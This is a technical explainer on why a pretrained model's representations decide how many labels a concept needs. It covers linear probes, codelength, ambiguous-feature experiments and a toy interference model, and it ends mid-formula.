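# How pretrained representations determine what a few labels can specify

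## Labels, probes and the choices that labels leave open

Modern AI models learn most of what they contain from unlabelled data. People then want the models to draw a particular distinction, such as between true and false statements or between harmful and harmless requests. They usually convey this distinction with labels, which are judgements about individual examples from humans or another trusted source. Good labels require money and expert time, so people want to use few of them. But a small set of labelled examples nearly always fits more than one distinction, and which one a model learns depends heavily on what it had already learned before it was given any labels.

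### What pretraining leaves in a model

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors in the network's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build general-purpose systems in stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, they start training with pretraining, running billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network over weeks or months. A language model typically predicts words in ordinary text during this stage, which requires no human judgement because the text contains the answer. The result is a pretrained model, a network that has learned a broad range of patterns but has not yet been adapted to a task.

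Each layer of such a model turns a text into a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The pattern of these activations is the model's representation of the text.

Passing an input through a network's layers can lose information about it but never add any, as Alain and Bengio (2016) stress in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The layers can, however, make the information easier for a simple classifier to use. Alain and Bengio fitted simple classifiers at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image network trained to sort photographs into categories. The classifier fitted to the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, even though the pixels contained all the information about the image that was available at deeper layers. The error fell almost continuously with depth, to 31% at the last block of layers.

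### Three ways to use labels

The cheapest way to put labels to work is a linear probe, which is the kind of classifier Alain and Bengio used. Someone runs each labelled example through the model, records the activations at one layer, and leaves the model's own weights alone. Write *h* for the list of activations. The probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* holds one weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that *p* comes out high on the examples labelled 1 and low on those labelled 0. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading without changing what they measure. In Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a current version takes the activations at the last token of a text; for a model with 7 billion weights, the probe has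 just 3,584.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when it writes an answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other limits of the method. Showing that information is present also requires a baseline, because a probe can do well even on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognising network before training, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

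Fine-tuning goes further and changes some or all of the model's own weights, so it can build features that pretraining did not supply. It has traditionally needed more labels. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the typical number at thousands to hundreds of thousands, although *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) notes successful uses with no more than a few hundred. The gap between fine-tuning and probing gives a rough measure of how much a model still had to learn. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) turns it into a ratio for the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence:

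(frozen − random) / (full − random),

where each term is a test score: "frozen" for a model whose main layers stay fixed, "full" for complete fine-tuning, and "random" for an untrained baseline. With invented scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, so pretraining had already supplied most of what fine-tuning could reach. (The frozen condition is slightly generous here, because the experiment still trained the numbers that encode individual tokens.)

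The third route, few-shot prompting, changes no weights. It places labelled examples in the model's input, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights, typically using 10 to 100 examples, as many as the input could hold. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, describing such prompting as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining.

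The same labels can yield quite different results depending on how they are used. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, gave a small model pairs of chatbot responses and measured how often it identified the one marked as better. They trained a linear probe and fine-tuned a classifier on the same 500 labelled pairs. They also prompted the model to judge the pairs with a written rubric instead of labelled examples, so the last row below is not a test of few-shot prompting.

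| Accuracy (%), Qwen 3 0.6B | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 57.7 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 56.5 | 85.5 | 57.2 |
| Prompt with a rubric | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |

Guessing gives 50%, and human annotators agree with one another on only about 63% of the HH-RLHF pairs. So the small model's activations carried a signal that its own answers did not show at all. Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned classifier was consistently better. Prompting works much better in larger models, and a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family reached 89.9% on Nectar this way.

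### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy depends on the score threshold that separates "yes" from "no". Much of the research on probes therefore reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose three positive examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

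AUROC is named after the area under a curve, which plots the share of positives scoring above the cut-off for "yes" against the share of negatives above it as the cut-off falls from the top. The curve moves to the right each time the cut-off passes a negative example, and its height there is the share of positives that outscore that negative. The area under the curve is the average of those heights, which is the probability just defined. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the proof with integrals. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC, so in their results a perfect score is 0, chance is 0.5 and lower is better.

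### Twenty film reviews

Suppose someone wants to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and labels ten favourable reviews 1 and ten unfavourable reviews 0. By chance, all the favourable reviews they labelled are long and all the unfavourable ones are short. The intended concept, the distinction the labeller has in mind, is "positive". But "long" fits all twenty labels just as well, which makes it a rival concept.

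Sentiment and length together give four kinds of review, but the labeled examples include only long positive reviews and short negative ones. A rule can assign either label to short positive reviews and either label to long negative ones, so four rules fit the examples: "positive", "long", "positive and long", and "positive or long". Another two thousand labeled reviews of the same two kinds would not eliminate any of them. A single short positive review labeled 1 eliminates "long" and "positive and long", and a single long negative review labeled 0 then eliminates "positive or long", leaving only "positive". Reviews like these two are disambiguating examples, on which the intended concept and a rival disagree.

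An ordinary test won't reveal the mistake either. If the test reviews come from the same source and every rave is again longer than every pan, a classifier that scores reviews only by length gets an AUROC of 1. On a test set of only short raves and long pans, it gets 0, because it ranks every pan above every rave.

Many more than four rules fit the twenty labels, because reviews differ in much besides tone and length. Any other property that divides the twenty reviews in the same way gives another rule that fits. A rule can also be arbitrary, such as one that keeps the twenty labels and assigns all other reviews by coin toss. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Which Features Matter* that any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point earlier with emeralds. He defined a thing as "grue" if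 it is green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone give no reason to expect the next ones to be green.

Twenty labelled reviews are too few to determine the weights of a linear probe on 3,584 activations. The reviews' activation vectors span at most twenty dimensions, so the weights can change in at least 3,564 independent directions without altering the probe's score on any labelled review. These changes can greatly alter its scores on other reviews.

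In real data, a competing interpretation of the task often fits most of the labels but not all. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) calls the general problem task ambiguity. It uses a set of bird photographs in which 95% of land birds appear against land and 95% of water birds against water, so sorting by bird and sorting by background agree on 95% of the photographs. Someone who labels twenty of them at random has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of getting no example that distinguishes the two.

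### Inductive bias

Several rules can fit the same labels, so a learner also needs an inductive bias, which is a preference among the rules that fit its examples. This bias is not a flaw, because without it the learner would have no basis for predicting anything about a new case.

Part of the bias comes from the learning method. Wu and Wei fit their last-token probe with a penalty on large weights, which favours the smallest weights that fit the labels. But small weights are enough only for a concept that already makes a large difference to the activations. If a review's tone shifts its activations strongly and its length shifts them weakly, the penalty makes the probe more likely to use tone. Pretraining therefore supplies much of the bias even for this simple learner, because it determined which differences between texts are large in the activations. Pretraining influences fine-tuning more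 directly. Warstadt and colleagues describe pretraining as setting the starting weights in the search for a rule, which makes some rules easier to reach than others.

With few-shot prompts, researchers can measure the bias from behaviour alone. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested a case very close to the film-review example. They prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sixteen reviews, eight of each class, labelled 0 or 1 with no hint of the task. Sentiment and one other property fitted the labels equally well. The other property might be length, the final punctuation mark, or whether the review concerned a film or a restaurant. They then tested the models on 1,200 reviews on which the two properties disagreed and counted how often the answers matched each. An even split would mean no bias. Both versions'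 answers generally matched sentiment much more often. A user who wanted to classify by length would have given the sixteen reviews the same labels, and would usually have got a sentiment classifier instead.

### Learning a concept and choosing between concepts

Two questions are easy to confuse: how many labels a learner needs for a concept when no other concept fits them, and which concept it learns when several do.

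To study the effect of the number of labels, researchers try to remove rival features, which fit the labels as well as the intended one does. Wu and Wei use minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. Both texts have the same topic and style, so those features cannot separate true from false. The words that differ can still introduce rivals. When Wu and Wei built pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they tracked words that kept appearing on only one side and used them on the other side in later pairs.

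Researchers can study which property a model learns by deliberately making the labels fit two properties. Warstadt and colleagues compared this setup with control experiments on the same family of language models. In the controls, the labels matched only one property, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". In the ambiguous experiments, they matched a superficial property equally well, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Models with little pretraining passed the controls but followed the superficial property in the ambiguous experiments. The controls alone would have shown that these models could represent the grammar, but not that they failed to favour it.

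A concept's salience is how strongly a representation favours it over other concepts that could explain the same data. Salience can be the basis for a formal account of how many labels a concept needs. The central claim is that a handful of labels can pick out a concept that a pretrained model's representation favours. A concept that the representation does not favour may need many more labels, or labels on examples where it and the alternatives disagree.

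## What it means for a concept to be salient

Researchers use the word "salient" loosely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of what strong models learn from weaker models' labels, treats the accuracy of a linear probe as one possible measure of salience. It then lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its open questions.

A concept is salient, as defined above, when the representation favours it over other concepts that fit the same labels. Salience is easy to confuse with three other properties: whether a probe can read the concept from the activations, how little data the probe needs to do so, and how much of the variation in the activations the concept accounts for. These properties often occur together, but experiments have shown that they can occur separately.

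### Reading a concept from the activations

A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it on new examples, usually measured by the probe's accuracy. Large models do well on this measure. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites an experiment in which Beaglehole and colleagues extracted linear subspaces (small sets of directions in the activations) for more than 500 concepts.

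Later training can make a concept easier to decode, even when some of the training labels are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, linear probes fitted with correct labels to a strong model's final activations averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks, while fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning the strong model on a weaker model's partly wrong labels before fitting the probe with correct ones raised the probe's accuracy to 78%.

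High accuracy can also mean very little. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, it used a control task from Hewitt and Liang that gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only memorise them. Yet at ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe got 96.3% of the random tags right and only 93.7% of the real ones.

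### The cost of extraction

Voita and Titov therefore measured how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover all the labels. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is almost zero when *p* is close to 1, and one bit when the probe gives each of two classes a probability of 1/2.

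Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the two build one as they go. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both then fit the same probe to that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online codelength:

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | activations in block *i* + 1),

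where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of classes, and *p*ᵢ is the probe fitted to the first *i* blocks. The sum runs over every block after the first.

Sixteen yes-or-no labels can be encoded in blocks that end at the fourth, eighth and sixteenth label, using a probe trained on the earlier blocks to predict each new one. For one concept, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on four labels. Encoding takes 4 bits for the first block and about 0.15 bits for each of the other twelve labels, or 5.8 bits in all. For another concept, the probe still predicts at chance after four labels and reaches 0.9 only after eight, so the total is 9.2 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second concept was harder to extract.

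In the ELMo experiment, codelength put the real tags ahead at every layer:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%), real / random tags | Codelength (kilobits), real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of ten versions of the probe, and codelength never did. A second method, which counts the probe's size toward the codelength instead of refitting the probe on growing blocks of data, gave similar totals. At layer 0, it pruned one hidden layer of the probe to 33 units for the real tags and 214 for the random ones, so the concept that a probe could learn from less data also needed a smaller probe.

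### How much of the activations a concept takes up

A concept might reliably shift one activation out of 3,584 and leave the rest alone. A probe could then read it perfectly, although it would explain almost none of the difference between one text's activations and another's. To measure this share, researchers reverse the direction of the probe and predict the activations from the concept:

*R*² = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*(*f*)‖² / E‖*h*‖².

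Here *h* is an input's list of activations with its average subtracted, *f* is the concept's value for that input, *ĥ*(*f*) is the best linear prediction of *h* from *f*, and E is the average over inputs. Another option is to list the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, in descending order of variance and see how far down the concept appears.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) applied these measures to small networks trained to compute two features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether four other bits contained an odd number of ones. After training, the networks computed both features perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output.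 Along the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance, and it stayed there until they kept at least four.

Part of the gap arose because networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A feature present in 10% of the training inputs also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

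A harder feature sometimes accounts for more variance than a simpler one. In ResNets, a family of image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier and the networks learned it first. In the bit-string networks, the hard feature was slightly ahead under some training settings. Finding a concept's share of variance in a particular model therefore requires measuring it.

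Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether this share affects what a new classifier learns. They froze the bit-string networks and trained new classifiers on their activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when the features predicted the labels only weakly, but relied increasingly on the easy one as both became more predictive. This may be because the easy feature needs only small weights, like tone in the film-review example. The networks were tiny and artificial, but the experiment links a property of the activations to which feature a new classifier relies on.

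### Represented but not preferred

The foundational evidence on language models comes from the control and ambiguous experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, mentioned earlier. They chose four linguistic features: whether the main verb ends in "-ing", whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, and whether it uses a particular grammatical construction (found in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not in "Sue is likely to sleep"). They also chose five surface features: whether the sentence starts with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or is in title case. Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gave 20 ambiguous tasks.

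In one of these tasks, every training sentence with an "-ing" main verb also contains "the", and no other training sentence does. "Cats who eat the mice are purring" would get the label 1, and "Cats who are eating mice purr" would get 0. In the test sentences, the two features no longer occur together, so "Cats who eat mice are purring" should get 1 if the model has learned the verb rule and 0 if it has learned to look for "the". The researchers built the test sentences from different templates so that a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

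Each model's linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels on these test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 that it always follows the surface feature, and 0 that it favours neither. If the test is balanced and the model is equally accurate on both classes, the score is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of answers that match the linguistic feature, so a model that matches it 75% of the time scores 0.5.

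The team pretrained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on every task with purely ambiguous examples, and in separate runs replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of those examples with disambiguating ones (10, 30 or 100 in a training set of 10,000 sentences). With nine control tasks and three learning rates, this came to 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

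Most models did nearly perfectly on the controls, where the labels fitted only one feature. The exceptions were the adjective and construction features, which models with less than 100 million words of pretraining learned poorly. Warstadt and colleagues left out of the overall comparison any run whose model and learning rate had failed the matching control. Across the remaining runs the choice of feature depended heavily on pretraining:

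| Words of pretraining | Overall choice on purely ambiguous data | Disambiguating examples needed before the linguistic feature prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | More than 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often linguistic, but still often surface | Shift already under way at 0% |

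A model pretrained on 10 million words could already learn several of the linguistic features when no other feature competed with them, but models needed about three thousand times as much text before they relied on those features over competing ones with any regularity.

The choice also depended on the competing feature. Most models used the linguistic features rather than sentence length even without disambiguating examples, which fits Si and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 relied on sentiment rather than length when given ambiguous film reviews. But the RoBERTa models were strongly biased toward title case over the linguistic features. When the competing feature was the presence of "the", only the public model usually chose the linguistic feature without disambiguating examples. So it makes little sense to call a concept salient without specifying the alternatives.

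The experiment has two weaknesses. The public model's training data differed from the others' in both amount and content, since it also included news and web pages. The controls used fine-tuning, which can create a feature that pretraining did not supply, so a model that passes a control may not have had the feature beforehand.

### What later work added

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) addressed the second weakness in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* by probing the same models with their weights frozen. On ten tasks about grammar and meaning, they estimated that 90% of the attainable improvement in probe scores came within the first 20 million words. Most of the reduction in codelength came before 100 million words. This supports the claim that representations of many linguistic features form early, though the probes did not test the same features as the ambiguous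 tasks. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harder tests of language understanding, most scores improved fastest beyond a billion words. They attribute this to other knowledge and skills that models acquire late, so it is not direct evidence that the models' preferences change late.

Conversely, a concept can become easier to extract while a model relies on it less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied models that classify whether one sentence implies another. Such models often predict that it does whenever the second sentence consists of consecutive words from the first. This shortcut fails on "The judge near the lawyer smiled", which does not imply "The lawyer smiled". An ordinary fine-tuned model got only 6.5% of these cases right. The best of several methods for discouraging the shortcut raised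 that to 57.6%.

The shortcut's cue was nevertheless easier for a probe to extract from the improved model. The cue's labels compressed by a factor of 4.7, compared with 3.2 in the ordinary fine-tuned model and 1.9 in the pretrained model before fine-tuning. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the cue tended to be easier to extract from models that relied less on the shortcut, although each correlation covered only six to eight models. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test which concept a new classifier trained on those activations would use. Ease of extraction does seem to matter when two features compete to predict the same labels. Lovering and colleagues found that a feature's codelength relative to its rival's helps predict which one a fine-tuned model will use.

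Codelength can also directly measure which rule a learner prefers. *What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) gives the example of a function that turns 3 into 6. The function turns 4 into 8 if it doubles, 7 if it adds three, and 6 if it always returns 6. For each rule, Kharitonov and Chaabouni add the rule's answers for new inputs to the training examples and compute the codelength of the combined data. The learner favours the rule with the shortest codelength.

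Codelength reveals preferences too weak to see in the answers. In one test, small networks learned to translate symbols and had to interpret "thrice" before a symbol they had only seen alone. They could triple the output or ignore the word, but in 100 training runs with one type of network, none followed either rule perfectly. With 36 examples of "thrice", the codelength was slightly shorter for tripling the output than for ignoring the word (62 against 71 nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits). With six examples, it was much shorter for ignoring the word (164 against 660 nats). A preference can therefore depend on the examples as well as on the learner.

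### Is the claim circular?

If "salient" just means "learned from few labels", then the claim that salient concepts need few labels is true by definition and explains nothing.

The objection hits codelength hardest. Voita and Titov point out that it is related to the area under the learning curve, the plot of a probe's accuracy against the number of labels. A concept with a short codelength is, almost by construction, one that the probe learned from few examples. Someone who ranked concepts by codelength and then found that the top ones needed fewer labels would have measured the same curve twice. (Excess description length, a later relative of codelength, also comes from training on successive labels.)

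Share of variance avoids the objection because computing it requires the concept's value for each input, but no trained classifier or learning curve. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) defines a similar measure, "representational salience", based on how similar a model's representations are for inputs that share some of their parts. According to its theory, a model cannot use a combination of parts whose salience is zero. When salience is measured in ways like these, the central claim could turn out to be false. For example, the classifiers in the bit-string experiment could have ignored the feature with more variance, but they did not ignore it.

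Another solution is to change the representation and keep the labels the same. Warstadt and colleagues gave the same ambiguous tasks to models with different amounts of pretraining, and those with more pretraining needed fewer disambiguating examples. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers first trained a strong model to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without telling it which replies people preferred, and then fine-tuned it on a weak model's judgements of such replies. With the extra training, the strong model recovered roughly 10 to 20% more of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own potential. The researchers intended this training to make the task more salient, but they did not measure salience separately in this experiment, so the gain may have another cause.

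Predicting how many labels a concept will need is harder, though Je and Raffel (2025) had some success in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 30 tasks, from law to sport, with 50 to 5,000 examples. The model improved on some tasks with few examples but barely improved on others until it had many more. Its accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably indicate which tasks would improve early.

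Their best predictor was how similarly a task's examples would change the model's weights. They took 32 labelled examples from those on which the model was least confident, and computed the direction in which each would push the weights. The more similar these directions were, the faster performance on the task improved with more data (a rank correlation of 0.675). For tasks left out of the fitting, the predicted area under the learning curve was off by 8.6% on average. The prediction is not circular, because the measurement involves no fine-tuning and no learning curve. But the measurement describes the fit between a model and a whole task, and would not show whether the examples push the model toward the intended concept or a rival one.

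*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested 118 possible predictors of how much training data a probe needs. The probes were trained on AI-written conversations to detect three things: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The need for data was measured on each of 14 test sets by the half-gain size, which is the number of training examples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The candidate predictors included how far apart the two classes lay in the activations and how many principal components a probe needed. None predicted the half-gain size better than the average half-gain size for the same concept.

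The best candidate was typically off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.9 for the concept's average. Its rank correlation was 0.60, but the best of 118 candidates would do as well by chance 44% of the time. This candidate was itself a half-gain size, measured on examples from the test set's own source, so even a direct count of the examples needed in one setting was a poor guide to the number needed in another. The set of needless refusals was the easiest by every measure taken on its own activations, but it had the third-largest half-gain size when the training examples were AI-written.

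The analysis could have missed a weak relationship between the activations and the half-gain size. It used only fourteen test sets, and the candidate predictors came from a simpler kind of probe than the one whose data needs they were meant to predict. The concept's average is also a demanding benchmark, because nobody can know it before training probes for that concept. But all 118 candidates described only the test set, and Checkervarty found a better guide, which was how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on the others. This measure put the three concepts in the right order.

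## Why some concepts cost fewer labels than others

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so *n* labels can single out one rule from at most 2ⁿ. A learner with no preference among a trillion rules needs at least 40 labels. If it already favours 32 of them, and the intended concept is one of the 32, five labels may be enough. Most of the theory on how many labels are needed to learn a concept is about where such preferences come from and how many labels they save.

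### Improbable concepts

Suppose a learner gives every rule a prior probability before it sees any labels, and the priors add up to at most 1. It can favour short rules by giving a rule that takes *L* bits to write down a prior of 2⁻ᴸ. A short rule that fits the labels is then unlikely to generalise badly. Blumer and colleagues made this Occam principle precise in 1987, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys it.

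Call a rule bad if it gets more than a share ε of cases wrong. The chance that a bad rule fits *m* randomly drawn examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than *e*^(−ε*m*). To keep the chance that any bad rule survives below δ, divide δ among the rules in proportion to their priors. A rule with prior *P* then has an allowance of δ*P*, and it stays within the allowance once

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln 1/*P* + ln 1/δ).

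If the learner always chooses the most probable rule that fits the labels, its choice is at least as probable as the intended concept, so the value of *m* for the intended concept is enough. With an error of ε = 0.1 and a failure chance of δ = 0.05, a concept with a prior of 2⁻⁵ needs about 65 labels, and one with a prior of 2⁻⁵⁰ needs about 377. Each halving of the prior adds about seven labels.

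These numbers of labels are guaranteed to be enough, but a learner can often manage with fewer. If the possible rules are equally probable and the learner can always find an example that splits the remaining ones in half, the first concept needs only 5 labels and the second 50. Noisy labels increase the number needed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a bound that applies even when a rule gets some of the labels wrong. The rule's error on new cases exceeds its error on the labelled ones by at most √((ln 1/*P* + ln 1/δ)/2*n*). Keeping that gap below 0.1 takes 324 labels for the first concept and 1,883 for the second.

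The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved guarantees of this kind for any prior over any set of concepts. A poor prior only increases the number of labels needed. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that favouring some decision trees over others tightens the bound if the preference matches the data and may loosen it otherwise. With a pretrained model, the prior is whatever preference pretraining produced, and nobody can simply look up its value for a concept such as "true".

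The guarantee is also limited to error on cases drawn from the same source as the labelled ones. If every favourable review in that source is long and every unfavourable one is short, a rule that labels long reviews favourable and short ones unfavourable has no error and satisfies the guarantee.

### Two concepts in the same activations

A small model of a representation shows how strength in the activations turns into label cost. Let each input have two properties, *s* and *t*, each equal to +1 or −1 with even chances and independent of the other. The salient concept is *s*, and the labeller intends *t*. The activations are

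*h* = *a s u* + *b t v* + noise,

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1, and *a* is larger than *b*. The noise has standard deviation σ in each of *D* dimensions (σ is a number here, not the squashing function from the logistic probe).

The simplest probe averages the activations of the examples labelled +1, subtracts the average for those labelled −1, and uses the difference as its weights. It classifies a new input by the sign of *w* · *h*. With *n* labels, half in each class, half of that difference is

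*w* = *a r u* + *b v* + (σ/√*n*) *g*,

where *r* is the average of *s* × *t* over the labelled examples and *g* is a list of *D* random numbers with standard deviation 1. The two properties are independent, but in a finite sample they rarely balance exactly, so *r* is typically about 1/√*n* in size. That accident is what makes a salient concept expensive to ignore.

On a new input, the intended concept contributes *b*²*t* to the score. The salient one contributes *a*²*rs*, with a typical size of *a*²/√*n*. The noise in the weights also meets the noise in the new input, which adds about σ²√(*D*/*n*). The intended concept outweighs both when

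*n* > (*a*/*b*)⁴ and *n* > *D*(σ/*b*)⁴.

These are the interference term and the noise term. Products of the salient concept and the noise also contribute, but never more than these two terms combined. More labels don't remove the noise along *v* in the new input. The fourth power arises because each strength counts twice, once in fitting the weights and once in scoring the new input.

If *a* is four times *b*, overcoming the interference takes 256 labels. A check without noise confirms that the probe begins to work at roughly this number. The probe fails when *a*²|*r*| exceeds *b*², which here means |*r*| > 1/16. With 256 labels, this happens about 32% of the time, and the probe then gets half of all inputs wrong, for an average error of 16%. With 1,024 labels, the average error is about 2%.

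Now add noise with σ = *b*/2 in 3,584 dimensions, the size of the probe described earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model. The noise cost is 224 labels. A probe for the salient concept reaches an error of about 2% with just four labels. For the intended concept, the same formulas give:

| Labels | Average error (%) | Average error (%) after shrinking *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 38 |
| 100 | 33 | 26 |
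| 500 | 18 | 12 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows the effect of using unlabelled data. Unlabelled activations vary most along *u*, so it is possible to find *u* without labels and shrink the activations along it until they vary no more than they do along *v*. The number of labels needed to overcome interference then falls from 256 to about 1.5. The number needed to overcome noise stays at 224, because the noise lies in thousands of other directions.

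Going further and equalising every direction would magnify the directions that contain only noise, raising the noise cost to 5,600. Discarding those directions would help if they could be identified, but a real model has concepts of every strength and no clear boundary between weak concepts and noise. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two strongest components of their bit-string networks, they lost the hard feature altogether.

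### When both concepts fit every label

So far the labelled examples have included all four combinations of *s* and *t*. Suppose instead that *s* and *t* agree on every labelled example, as length and tone did in the twenty film reviews. Then *r* = 1, and the weights approach *a u* + *b v* as labels are added. On a new input where *s* and *t* disagree, the score is (*b*² − *a*²)*t*, which has the wrong sign whenever *a* is larger than *b*. More labels of the same kind don't correct this error, because they only bring the weights closer to *a u* + *b v*.

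If a share *q* of the labelled examples are disambiguating, then *r* = 1 − 2*q*. The probe gets the disagreeing inputs right when *b*² > *a*²(1 − 2*q*), or

*q* > ½(1 − *b*²/*a*²).

With *a*/*b* = 4, this is about 47%. The mean-difference probe needs a training set in which the two concepts are almost uncorrelated.

Averaging labelled examples has the weakness of giving each one equal influence. A logistic probe instead adjusts its weights in proportion to each example's error, the label minus the predicted probability. Once it predicts the examples where tone and length agree well, they hardly affect it, and a few badly misclassified examples can change the direction of the weights. Without noise, one can be enough, as with three reviews of which one is long and favourable, one short and unfavourable, and one short and favourable. The smallest weights that separate these reviews by a fixed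 margin lie entirely along the direction for tone. The labels fit both "positive" and "positive or long", but the preference for small weights selects "positive".

With noise in thousands of directions, a logistic probe can also memorise a single disambiguating label from the noise in its input, so in practice it will usually need more than one such label. But they can still be a small share of the total. With unlimited labels, 1% of them disambiguating, a logistic probe in the noisy example above would get about 80% of the disagreeing inputs right, while the mean-difference probe would get almost none right.

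### Geometry measured in real networks

Psychologists have long studied sorting by class averages, which they call prototype learning. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, applied it to a ResNet50 already trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They chose 1,000 new kinds, such as coatis and numbats, and tested how well the averages separated each pair. Accuracy was 98.6% with five photographs of each kind and 92.0% with one. On raw pixels or the activations of an untrained network, it was around 50 to 65%.

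Their theory predicts the error for each pair from the shape of the two clouds of activations. For inputs of class A, with *m* examples per class, the error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

½ [*S* + (*R*_B²/*R*_A² − 1)/*m*] / √(1/(*D*_A *m*) + *O*_B/*m* + *O*_A).

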